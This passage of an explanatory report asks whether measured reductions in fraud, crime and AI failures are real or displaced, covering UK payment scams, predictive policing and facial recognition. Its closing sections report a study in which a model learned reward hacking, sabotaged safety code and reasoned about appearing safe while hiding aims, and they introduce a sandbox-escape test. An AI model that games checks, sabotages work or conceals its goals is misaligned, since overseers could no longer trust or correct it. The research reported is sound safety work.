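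This comparison could miss some substitution. The figures begin in 2022, after authentication was introduced, so they leave out any switch that criminals made at the start. Authentication may also have stopped password theft from growing. If so, some criminals who would otherwise have started stealing passwords may have turned to deception instead, and the figures would show no fall in password theft. The EBA and ECB themselves advise caution about trends over only three years.

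Total payment fraud rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024, according to EBA (2025). As a share of the value of all payments, it was "stable" at about 0.002%. This is partly because people also made more payments, but a rise of this size would hardly show in a figure rounded to 0.002% anyway.

### Britain: did criminals switch?

UK Finance has comparable figures for both kinds of fraud from 2020 onward. A case is one defrauded card or account, so a victim with two stolen cards counts as two cases.

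| Year | Unauthorised losses | Unauthorised cases | Authorised losses | Authorised cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £784m | 2.91m | £421m | 155,000 |
| 2021 | £730m | 2.91m | £583m | 196,000 |
| 2022 | £727m | 2.78m | £485m | 207,000 |
| 2023 | £709m | 2.73m | £460m | 232,000 |
| 2024 | £744m | 3.44m | £484m | 231,000 |
| 2025 | £703m | 3.81m | £576m | 248,000 |

From 2020 to 2025, unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and authorised losses rose by £156 million. If criminals who switched from unauthorised to authorised fraud stole as much as before, switching would explain at most about half of the rise. Even that is doubtful, because both kinds of loss fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024. If criminals were mainly switching, one would usually fall as the other rose.

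Losses to remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into someone's account online, by phone or through an app, fell from £197 million in 2020 to £104 million in 2025. Losses to people posing as banks or the police also fell, from £91 million to £56 million. A switch from one kind of fraud to another was most likely to show up here, because a criminal who can no longer log in might instead phone the customer, pretend to be her bank, and tell her to move her money to a "safe account".

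The growth came from scams in which victims knowingly pay the scammer, such as purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. These losses more than doubled, from about £200 million to £437 million. Losses to criminals who impersonate someone or divert a genuine payment fell from £220 million to £139 million. Banks can fight diverted payments by checking that the name on the account matches the name the customer typed. That check can expose a criminal posing as the customer's solicitor, but not a fake investment firm with an account in its own name. Some criminals may have switched to the first kind of scam for this reason, but the fall in the other losses is only a third the size of the rise.

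Some fraud that relies on deceiving the customer is also counted as unauthorised. Criminals increasingly trick people into reading out the one-time codes meant to protect their cards, and banks class this as unauthorised fraud because the criminal makes the payment. Cases of remote fraud using stolen card details rose from 2.4 million in 2020 to 3.2 million in 2025, while losses fell slightly, from £453 million to £424 million. Measured by losses, the banks were containing the fraud, but many more people had to report a fraud and replace a card.

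### Who loses the money

British banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud. In the EEA, customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85% of losses from transfer fraud. If €100 million of fraud moved from cards to transfers and these shares stayed the same, customers would lose about €85 million instead of €38 million, although the total stolen was the same. A bank that counted only its own losses would see them fall.

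Authentication may have shifted some of the loss to customers. The EBA and ECB suggest that banks in some countries may treat any payment that passed the check as one the customer authorised, which can leave the customer without a refund. How losses are split depends heavily on the country. Austrian payment firms bore about 40% of transfer fraud losses, far more than firms in most of the EEA.

### What British banks now have reason to count

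On 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for many British victims of authorised fraud. The victim's bank must normally refund up to £85,000 within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who was too careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between accounts at the same bank.

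Most large banks had already joined a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and other firms refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own guarantee. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the type of transfer involved.) The receiving bank, which held the criminal's account, generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to count the scam money coming in.

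The receiving firm now pays half of the reimbursement, and Frontier Economics found that the rule changed incentives most clearly for receiving firms. They began to monitor incoming payments more closely and look for mule accounts. One firm from outside the old code said the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It then introduced new machine-learning models and began to hold risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Another interviewee thought the whole industry had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

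A bank has less reason to count the scams that the rule leaves out. Customers reported about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 were in scope, according to PSR (2026). The regulator's headline figure is that victims got back 88% of the money they lost, but this covers only claims in scope. Frontier Economics estimated that firms refunded 65% of all scam losses after the rule, up from 54%. Victims gained from the increase, but a person who reads "88%" may be surprised to get nothing back after paying a fake crypto exchange.

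### Did the rule reduce fraud?

On the first anniversary of the APP reimbursement rule, the regulator, the PSR, cited a fall in claims as evidence that the rule was working. "Claim volumes are down – this shows that firms are stepping up and stopping fraud", it wrote in *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*. Claims could also have fallen because criminals had moved to payments the rule didn't cover, or because victims of recent scams had not yet noticed the fraud.

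Frontier Economics dealt with the second problem by assigning each scam to the date it happened and counting only those that victims reported within six months. On that basis, the monthly value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was 21% lower in the year after the rule than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

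It is unclear how much of this the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The evaluators relied on interviews and on the pattern across firms, which showed the largest falls where fraud had been highest. That is consistent with the rule pushing lax firms to catch up, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Losses were also falling before the rule took effect, down 18% to £145 million in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Some of that fall may reflect banks preparing for the rule, which the regulator had finalised in December 2023.

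The evaluators concluded that the rule was a key driver but did not say exactly how much of the fall it caused. The regulator, the PSR, however, attributed the whole fall to the rule, and its managing director, David Geale, said that "the evidence is clear".

UK Finance's figures show authorised losses rising by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. The results differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, not when the scam happens. Victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of those counted in 2025 began before the rule. Frontier Economics found that its data matched UK Finance's once it used claim dates and left out investment scams.

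The delay is a less convincing explanation for purchase scams, because buyers usually notice fairly soon when their goods don't arrive. Losses from these scams rose from £86 million in 2023 to £118 million in 2025. More victims may have come forward once they could expect a refund, but the evaluators found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected reported fraud.

Some of the fraud probably moved. Which? (2026), the consumer group, drew attention to sharp increases in the transfers that the rule excludes. UK Finance's figures show them clearly:

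| Type of scam payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International: number | 5,983 | 12,312 |
| International: value | £49.9m | £69.6m |
| Within the same bank: number | 4,868 | 17,959 |
| Within the same bank: value | £6.7m | £9.2m |

Interviewees also told Frontier Economics that criminals were shifting to channels the rule doesn't cover, including cryptocurrency. The evaluators could not tell how much of the increase in international scams the rule had caused. If the rule caused all of the increase, the extra losses would be £39 million a year, more than half of the £73 million saved. The £39 million excludes cryptocurrency losses, for which there was no reliable figure.

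The displacement affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Subtracting the £39 million, and adding £18 million for recent scams that victims have yet to report, gives anything from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still considers a gain likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, since fraud by deception through bank transfers grew by about 40% in Europe in 2024.

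Unlike preventing a scam, refunding the victim doesn't reduce what criminals earn. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund, so criminals usually kept the money and the banks covered the loss. Refunds do spare victims the financial loss, which is a large part of the harm.

### The banks' case for stopping the payment

Banks argue that they can protect customers even though they can't stop criminals from trying. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online, often with an advert or a social media post, and another 17% begin with a call or text. In these cases, the criminal has already reached the customer through another company's service by the time the bank sees the payment.

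In April 2025, two vulnerable customers went into a British bank branch to withdraw £15,000 for roofers they had already paid £16,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men. The customers kept their £15,000, but they would also have kept it if the men had driven away to look for victims on another street.

Stopping a payment can also reduce fraud overall, because some scams take a lot of work. A romance scam involves nearly ten payments on average, often after months of messages. If the bank convinces the victim that she is being scammed after the second payment, she won't make the rest, and the criminal has to start again with someone new. Starting again takes less work if AI writes the messages, so stopping payments may then reduce fraud by less.

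The sums banks report as prevented are harder to interpret. UK Finance says its members stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. If a thief tries to spend £200 on a stolen card five times and the bank blocks every attempt, it can count £1,000 as prevented, even if he would have stopped after one success. The total also rises when criminals attack more often, and UK Finance takes the 11% increase in 2025 as a sign that they did.

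With authorised fraud, the customer may still want to pay after the bank refuses. Some firms have specialist staff who phone her and try to change her mind, which they call "breaking the spell". If that fails, she may send the money from an account at another bank, and the first bank will still report one fewer loss.

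## Predictive policing and police cameras

Criminologists have tried harder than banks or supermarkets to find out whether crime prevented in one place moves elsewhere. They have tested police patrols in randomised experiments, and in some they also counted crimes in nearby streets or in the hours after a patrol. Most of this research has found less displacement than critics of targeted policing expect, although a very large experiment in Bogotá found signs that property crime had moved nearby.

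### How past crimes become a patrol map

Some police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen next, so that officers can patrol there. Philadelphia's police tested one such program, HunchLab, in 2015. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, describe how it made its maps:

1. The software divided the city into squares 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide, each little bigger than a city block.
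2. For each square, it took in the crimes police had recorded there over periods from the past three days to the past year. It added other facts, such as household incomes, the density of bus stops and the day of the week.
3. It trained on several years of crime records. One simple model predicted whether a crime would occur in each square, the next model corrected its mistakes, and the process repeated several hundred times.
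4. It turned the result into an expected number of crimes for each square and highlighted the squares with the highest numbers.

In the experiment, HunchLab highlighted three squares per police district for each eight-hour shift. In districts where officers never saw the maps, these squares and the ones around them covered about 7% of the area and had about 14% of the property crimes, so the forecasts were about twice as good as picking areas at random. HunchLab would probably have done better in normal use, because the experiment required three squares even in quiet districts. The software also varied the squares slightly, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

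### When patrols change the record

Predictive policing software learns from recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 100 offences a month, of which victims report 30. Police patrol the northern one heavily and discover another 30 offences there, but only 10 in the south. The records now show 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south, so the software sends more patrols north, where they discover even more offences. This seems to confirm the forecast, although both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. People in the north are also more likely to be stopped or arrested than people who behave the same way in the south.

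This feedback should be strongest for offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. Police usually record a burglary because a victim calls them. The property crime forecasts in Philadelphia covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so patrols probably distorted those records less than they would have drug records.

Patrols can also lower recorded crime. If they prevent burglaries in the north, fewer are recorded there, and the software may send the officers elsewhere just as their presence is working. As with the invented shop's cameras, the crimes prevented can offset the additional crimes discovered, so recorded crime stays the same even though the patrols are working.

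### Marked cars in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues left out the airport and the district with the least crime, then randomly assigned Philadelphia's other 20 police districts to four groups of five:

| Group | What the police did |
|---|---|
| Control | Patrolled as usual, without the maps |
| Awareness | Told officers about the highlighted squares at the start of the shift and asked them to go there when they could |
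| Marked car | Did the same, and assigned one marked police car to those squares |
| Unmarked car | Did the same, and assigned one unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes |

The property crime test ran for three months in summer 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day. Only the marked cars seemed to help. Property crime in the areas they patrolled was 31% lower than in the equivalent areas of the control districts. But the 95% interval ran from a fall of 73% to a rise of 78%, so the cars may have made no difference.

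The result is uncertain because few crimes happen in a handful of blocks during one shift. The equivalent areas of all five control districts had only 68 property crimes in three months. If the 31% reduction is right, the five marked cars prevented about 21 crimes, or one per car every three weeks. In the highlighted squares alone, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) found in *Was the pope to blame?* that the share of days with a property crime was 60% lower with marked cars. They calculated that the experiment had only about a 14% chance of confirming even an effect that large. Patrolling areas 15 times the size would have raised the chance to about 85%.

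It is hard to tell whether thieves moved to the next block, because the researchers did not report displacement to adjacent squares separately. Officers could not stay inside the highlighted squares, partly because many streets were one-way, so the researchers counted the adjacent squares as part of the patrolled area. If thieves moved one square over, their crimes there would have offset part of the measured fall.

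A rough calculation suggests that crime in the adjacent squares did not rise. The highlighted squares alone had a property crime on about 15 days in the control districts and 6 days in the marked-car districts, summing the days across all five districts in each group. The difference of about 9 is less than half of the estimated 21 crimes prevented, so the rest of the reduction probably came from the adjacent squares. With numbers this small, though, a few extra break-ins could change the conclusion.

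Taylor and Ratcliffe also plotted weekly property crime for whole districts. Crime dipped below the expected range only in the districts with marked cars. One would not expect that dip if thieves had just moved elsewhere in the same district. The dip began before the patrols did, probably because of how the researchers smoothed the data, and they called the graph "not definitive".

Crime did not seem to move to later hours either. In the eight hours after the marked cars left, the chance of a property crime in the same areas was about 40% lower than in the control districts, though this result was also not statistically significant. This may be diffusion of benefits, with thieves staying away because they did not know the car had gone. But the researchers had to use the time each crime was reported. A driver whose car window was broken at noon might not have found out until after work, so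 some of the evening fall may be daytime thefts that the patrols prevented.

Even if no thief moved, the patrols could have reduced crime on some streets by leaving others with less protection. Philadelphia took the cars and officers from other duties, which may have slowed responses to calls elsewhere.

The researchers also tested the patrols against violent crime that winter, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. Violence was 24% higher in the districts with marked cars and 56% higher in the awareness districts than in the control districts. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the equivalent areas of the control districts had only 24 violent crimes, so the differences amount to about 6 and 13 crimes. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programmes, rates the Philadelphia programme "Ineffective", though "Inconclusive" would be fairer. It describes both increases,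 and the fall in property crime, as statistically significant, but the researchers' paper does not.

An earlier trial in Los Angeles gave clearer results. According to Taylor and Ratcliffe, the researchers randomly chose the days when police would use the software's forecasts. On those days, more patrol time was associated with significantly less property crime across whole police divisions. Division-wide counts include most crimes that move a few streets away, so local displacement is an unlikely explanation. Another trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, was also small and found a reduction that was not statistically significant.

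### Bogotá's search for spillovers

In 2016 the city of Bogotá ran a much larger experiment, without AI. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets (each the stretch between two junctions) with high or moderate crime to four groups. For eight months, one group got twice as much patrol time, one got better city services such as repaired street lights and rubbish collection, one got both, and one got neither.

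The researchers designed the experiment to detect spillovers. An earlier version of their study, Blattman, Green and colleagues' *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), reports that they tracked recorded crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres. Police devices logged officers' locations every 30 seconds. On the 756 streets with extra patrols, officers spent about 77 more minutes a day, on top of the usual 92. Each patrol area had about 130 streets, so the extra time on two of them took only about a minute a day from each of the others. A lack of police was therefore probably not the reason for any rise in crime nearby.

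The 2019 version gives these estimates for the eight months:

| Where or what | Change in recorded crimes |
|---|---|
| Streets that got patrols or services | About 100 fewer |
| Whole city | About 800 more, or 2% |
| Property crime, whole city | 990 more |
| Violent crime, whole city | 177 fewer |

None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between property crime and violent crime was. The 2021 version concludes that the measures had modest effects on the treated streets and that crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. It rules out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

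The estimated increase is too large for displacement alone to explain. If crime fell by 100 on the treated streets and rose by 800 across the city, it must have risen by about 900 on the streets nearby. Only about 100 prevented crimes could have moved there. Unless displaced offenders began to offend far more often, much of the 900 is probably statistical error. The Bogotá results are therefore stronger evidence that the programme brought little overall benefit than that it made the city more dangerous.

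Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, explains why smaller studies could miss displacement. In his example, reported in Méndez Beck's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, police patrol 50 streets that have 10 crimes each, and all crime on those streets stops. Each street has 20 neighbouring streets, and the 500 crimes spread evenly across these 1,000 neighbours. A fall from 10 crimes to none is easy to detect, but an average rise of half a crime per street is easily lost in ordinary variation. A researcher might therefore report a large success and "no evidence of displacement" even though every crime had moved.

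The 75 streets that got both patrols and services did much better, with recorded crime falling by about 46%, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a policing research centre's summary of the 2021 study. The combination may work, but 75 streets is a small group, and by chance they started with more crime than the others. The 2019 version put the fall at 57% and advised caution.

The contrast between property and violent crime makes sense. A thief still wants money after a patrol car passes, and can look for a phone to steal round the corner. If the patrol car interrupts two men about to fight outside a bar, they may have calmed down by the time it leaves. But the evidence on the most serious violence is weak. The 2019 version reported a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city in its summary, but a 1% fall in homicides and sexual assaults in its main text. The summary of the 2021 version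 mentions neither figure.

Bogotá also provides some evidence on feedback between patrols and records. Researchers surveyed about 24,000 people and found that only about 27% of victims had reported the crime to the police. People on the treated streets were no more likely than others to say they would report a crime. Extra patrols did not noticeably increase arrests or drug seizures either, though both were rare enough that a moderate increase could have gone undetected. The patrols do not seem to have distorted Bogotá's crime records much, but police were not using those records to update a patrol map every day.

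### How often researchers find displacement

Reviews of many studies give a more encouraging picture than Bogotá. The review by Guerette and Bowers, which found displacement and diffusion of benefits about equally often, covered 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. The balance depends on what the researchers looked for, as the breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* shows:

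| What could change | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in checks for effects on other places, which made up nearly half of the total. In the other 300 checks, researchers found displacement 28% of the time and diffusion 17% of the time. The two were tied overall partly because researchers looked at places so often. Still, they found no displacement in most checks of each type. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

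These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and that reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The review also excluded studies that were mainly about targeted police tactics, so it is not direct evidence about patrols.

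Reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. One review of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the places with the most crime, included five studies that checked for displacement. None found that a substantial amount of crime had immediately moved to the surrounding area, and four found possible diffusion. The later review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues also found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. The Bogotá researchers counted nine larger studies, of which six reported diffusion and three reported harmful spillovers.

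The Bogotá findings weaken these results but don't overturn them. Half of the earlier hot spots studies had fewer than 30 treated places in each group, which makes small increases on many nearby streets hard to detect. The studies also mainly measured displacement about 150 metres away, according to J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*. Bogotá may also differ from the American cities where most of the research took place. It seems fair to expect patrols to usually displace only part of the crime they prevent, and to check more carefully for displacement when the crime is theft.

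### Can removing an opportunity prevent a crime?

The criminologist Ronald Clarke argued that changing the situations in which crimes happen can reduce crime, even when offenders' motives stay the same. Situational crime prevention assumes that people weigh the effort, risk and reward of a crime, however briefly. If a crime becomes harder, some people will decide it isn't worth the trouble, and not all of them will look for another. The criminologist Nick Tilley argues that if removing every lock and alarm would increase crime, then adding them must be able to reduce it.

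The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that a casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from his local shop is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket to do it. Even a committed thief needs time to learn about a new area or a new kind of crime, and he commits fewer crimes while he learns. After police and the local authority acted against street prostitution in one part of London, many of the women gave it up instead of moving, because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

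Similar reasoning helps explain diffusion of benefits. Even offenders who know where the patrols or cameras end may decide the remaining targets offer too little reward for the effort.

Critics reply that researchers have looked mainly for the same crime a few streets away. If a burglar takes up online fraud, his old neighbourhood reports fewer burglaries, and his new victims may live in another country. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that studies can miss offenders who move to another police force's area or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. Its table supports the critics' point, since only 5% of the checks looked for a change in the timing of crimes, and 9% for a change in method.

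Defenders of situational prevention reasonably argue that if crime moves, researchers are most likely to find it in the surrounding streets, because offenders prefer places they know. But offenders may also know places several miles away, such as the area around a former home or a friend's neighbourhood. The argument also doesn't address changes in the type of crime, for which the evidence is thinner.

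Offenders expect to move their crimes more often than the crime figures suggest. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study by Summers and Rossmo, who asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. About 63% said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day. Those who said they would try again may not always do so. Still, the answers fit the Bogotá results better than they fit the idea that displacement hardly ever happens.

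As with shoplifting, the offender's motive probably matters most. Blattman and colleagues cite research from Mexico, where drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and from India, where drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. Clarke's argument is persuasive for casual offences, but a police force shouldn't assume it applies equally to organised crime.

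### Facial recognition cameras in Croydon

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) usually runs live facial recognition from vans. From October 2025 to March 2026 it tried fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at two places on Croydon's high street. The cameras compared passers-by's faces with a watchlist drawn up no more than 24 hours earlier, and officers nearby responded to matches. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

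The arrests are a substantial result in themselves. Those arrested included people wanted for kidnap, rape and serious sexual assault, and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the Met reported one false alert, after which officers briefly stopped someone and let them go.

A supermarket can use its watchlist to send a known thief away, but the police can take a wanted person into custody, which also stops him from offending in the next town. About 39% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place outside Croydon, so other areas may have benefited too. But people who know they are wanted may start to avoid the high street, and another drug dealer may replace one who is arrested.

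The 10.5% fall in crime is much weaker evidence than the arrests. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the operations would have totalled about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months, and the cameras were on only during operations. The arrests might have reduced crime when the cameras were off if they removed some prolific offenders. But the Met has not shown that they did, and many other things could have changed between one winter and the next.

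The figures do not compare Croydon with similar town centres that did not get fixed cameras, where crime may also have fallen. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after a bad period often improve anyway. The Met had also used facial recognition vans there before. If some of those deployments fell in the earlier period, the figures compare two ways of using facial recognition rather than Croydon with and without it.

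The Met's announcement also gives no crime figures for the surrounding streets, so it cannot show whether crime moved there or fell there too. It does not give the number of crimes behind the 10.5%, define the area that figure covers, or cite an independent evaluation. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for British police forces on AI tools, advises them to consider an outside evaluator for higher-risk systems. It recommends a randomised trial or, failing that, a comparison of changes in two groups before and after the tool is introduced. It doesn't mention displacement, so a force could follow the advice without checking whether crime had moved to nearby streets.

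The Met can make that check more easily than a supermarket can, because it already records crime across nearly all of London. It could compare Croydon's high street with the surrounding streets and with similar town centres.

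## Language models that fail fewer safety tests

AI developers test a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving it difficult prompts and counting how many of its answers or actions are unacceptable. If a new version fails less often than the last, they usually describe it as safer, and in the situations they tested it often is. But someone in despair may get an excellent answer from a chatbot and still come to harm. A model that behaves well in a chat may also behave badly as an agent, carrying out long tasks such as programming with little supervision.

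### How OpenAI grades answers to people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company reported later that month that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains where such figures come from:

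1. Staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to what good and bad answers look like, and outside clinicians reviewed them.
2. They used the guides to train the model.
3. They estimated how often answers in real conversations fell short of the guides, before and after the update.
4. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones.
5. Automated graders scored the model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each topic.

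| Topic | Fall in inadequate answers, real use | Fall according to clinicians | Adequate answers in the automated test | Weekly users showing signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% | 0.07% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% | 0.15% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but of different sizes. On psychosis and mania, inadequate answers fell from 73% to 8% in the automated test, a relative drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated test used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as its baseline. If that version was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians should have found the larger drop.

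They may have graded different conversations. But OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and track its progress, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides better than it learned to satisfy a psychiatrist, as Goodhart's law would predict. The clinicians' lower figures therefore seem safer to quote.

The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. If their disagreements were random, they would have made the measured improvement between the models smaller than the true one.

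OpenAI's account does not give the original rate of inadequate answers in real use. A 65% fall would leave 7% of answers inadequate if one in five was inadequate before, and 0.7% if one in fifty was. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a week, about 150,000 show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each got one answer, about 10,500 answers would be inadequate in the first case and 1,050 in the second.

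These estimates also depend on detecting who is in distress. Signs of suicidal planning are rare, so OpenAI's detector will flag some people who are safe. It will also miss some who are at risk, such as people who only hint at their plans, and nobody grades the answers they get. The company warns that its guides and methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI built a separate test of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time.

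### What happens after a good answer

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he plans to kill himself. The old model sympathises and changes the subject, while the new one gives him a crisis line number and urges him to call his sister. A clinician would mark the new answer as much better. The man might well phone his sister, but OpenAI's figures would be the same if he closed the app and told nobody, or took the conversation to another company's chatbot.

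The estimated share of users in danger has a similar weakness. If it fell from 0.15% to 0.1% next year, fewer users might be suicidal, or suicidal users might have stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Some might have stopped because ChatGPT had become more cautious and kept referring them elsewhere.

Still, some answers are harmful in themselves. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. A chatbot that agrees with him may make him worse. An update that stops ChatGPT from agreeing doesn't treat his illness, but it removes ChatGPT's contribution to it, which is the part of the harm OpenAI is most clearly responsible for.

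Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether they are better off. OpenAI could have given the update to randomly chosen users a few weeks early and asked both them and the users still waiting how they were, much as Instagram once did with its well-being changes. Keeping a safer model from suicidal users for months would be hard to defend, but a short delay for some of them is less of a problem because a company can rarely release an update to everyone at once.

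### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

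The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. This doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT more. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for that reason.

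Random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's design. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, though the advantage shrank or disappeared among heavy users. But people used the engaging voice for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm or good the voice did by increasing their use.

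People assigned to personal topics became less dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own, but they were also slightly lonelier. A company that measured only one of these outcomes would want more or less personal conversation depending on which one it measured. OpenAI's grading of answers for emotional reliance could not reveal such a trade-off, because it doesn't measure users' loneliness.

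These differences were all small, and the participants were not in crisis. They were 40 years old on average, most had never used a companion chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, and none about whether the October update, which came later, prevented any suicides.

### Training that worked in chat and failed in agents

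A developer can also improve its test results by training the model on situations that resemble the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed that this can leave the underlying problem in place.

The study began with reward hacking, a form of specification failure. Developers train models to program by rewarding them when their code passes automatic checks. Sometimes a model finds a trick that gets code past the checks even though it doesn't do the job. The researchers took a model that had not yet had this training, gave it documents describing such tricks, and trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to them.

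The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear safe while concealing other aims.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer it towards better ones. The training prompts resembled normal chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

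A developer that looks only at total failures could easily miss that a model hasn't improved on agentic tests. Suppose the developer runs 900 chat tests and 100 agentic ones, and the model fails 30% of each. After safety training, it fails 1% of the chat tests but still fails 30% of the agentic ones. Total failures drop by 87%, from 300 to 39, but the model is no safer for people who let it work on their code.

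Three remedies worked:

- Preventing the cheating. If the model never learned to cheat on its programming tasks, the wider misbehaviour did not develop.
- Varying the safety training, so that it covered agentic tasks as well as chats.
- Telling the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable in that setting. The researchers call this "inoculation prompting". The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

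According to the researchers, inoculation works because a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and permission to cheat breaks that association. Inoculation and the prevention of cheating both address the cause of the misbehaviour. More varied safety training still treats the symptom, though in more situations, and could leave gaps where the developer failed to anticipate a situation. Inoculation also has a drawback, because a model that cheats on nearly every programming task is not much use for programming.

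The researchers had taught the model about the tricks and chosen tasks vulnerable to them, so 12% is not an estimate of how often Claude sabotages its users' code. The study is better evidence that a model's scores on chat tests can improve while its other behaviour does not.

### Claude in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has since built a test that gives Claude a routine task in a deliberately flawed sandbox and places something useful outside it (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Developers usually run agents inside one, but sandboxes sometimes have flaws.

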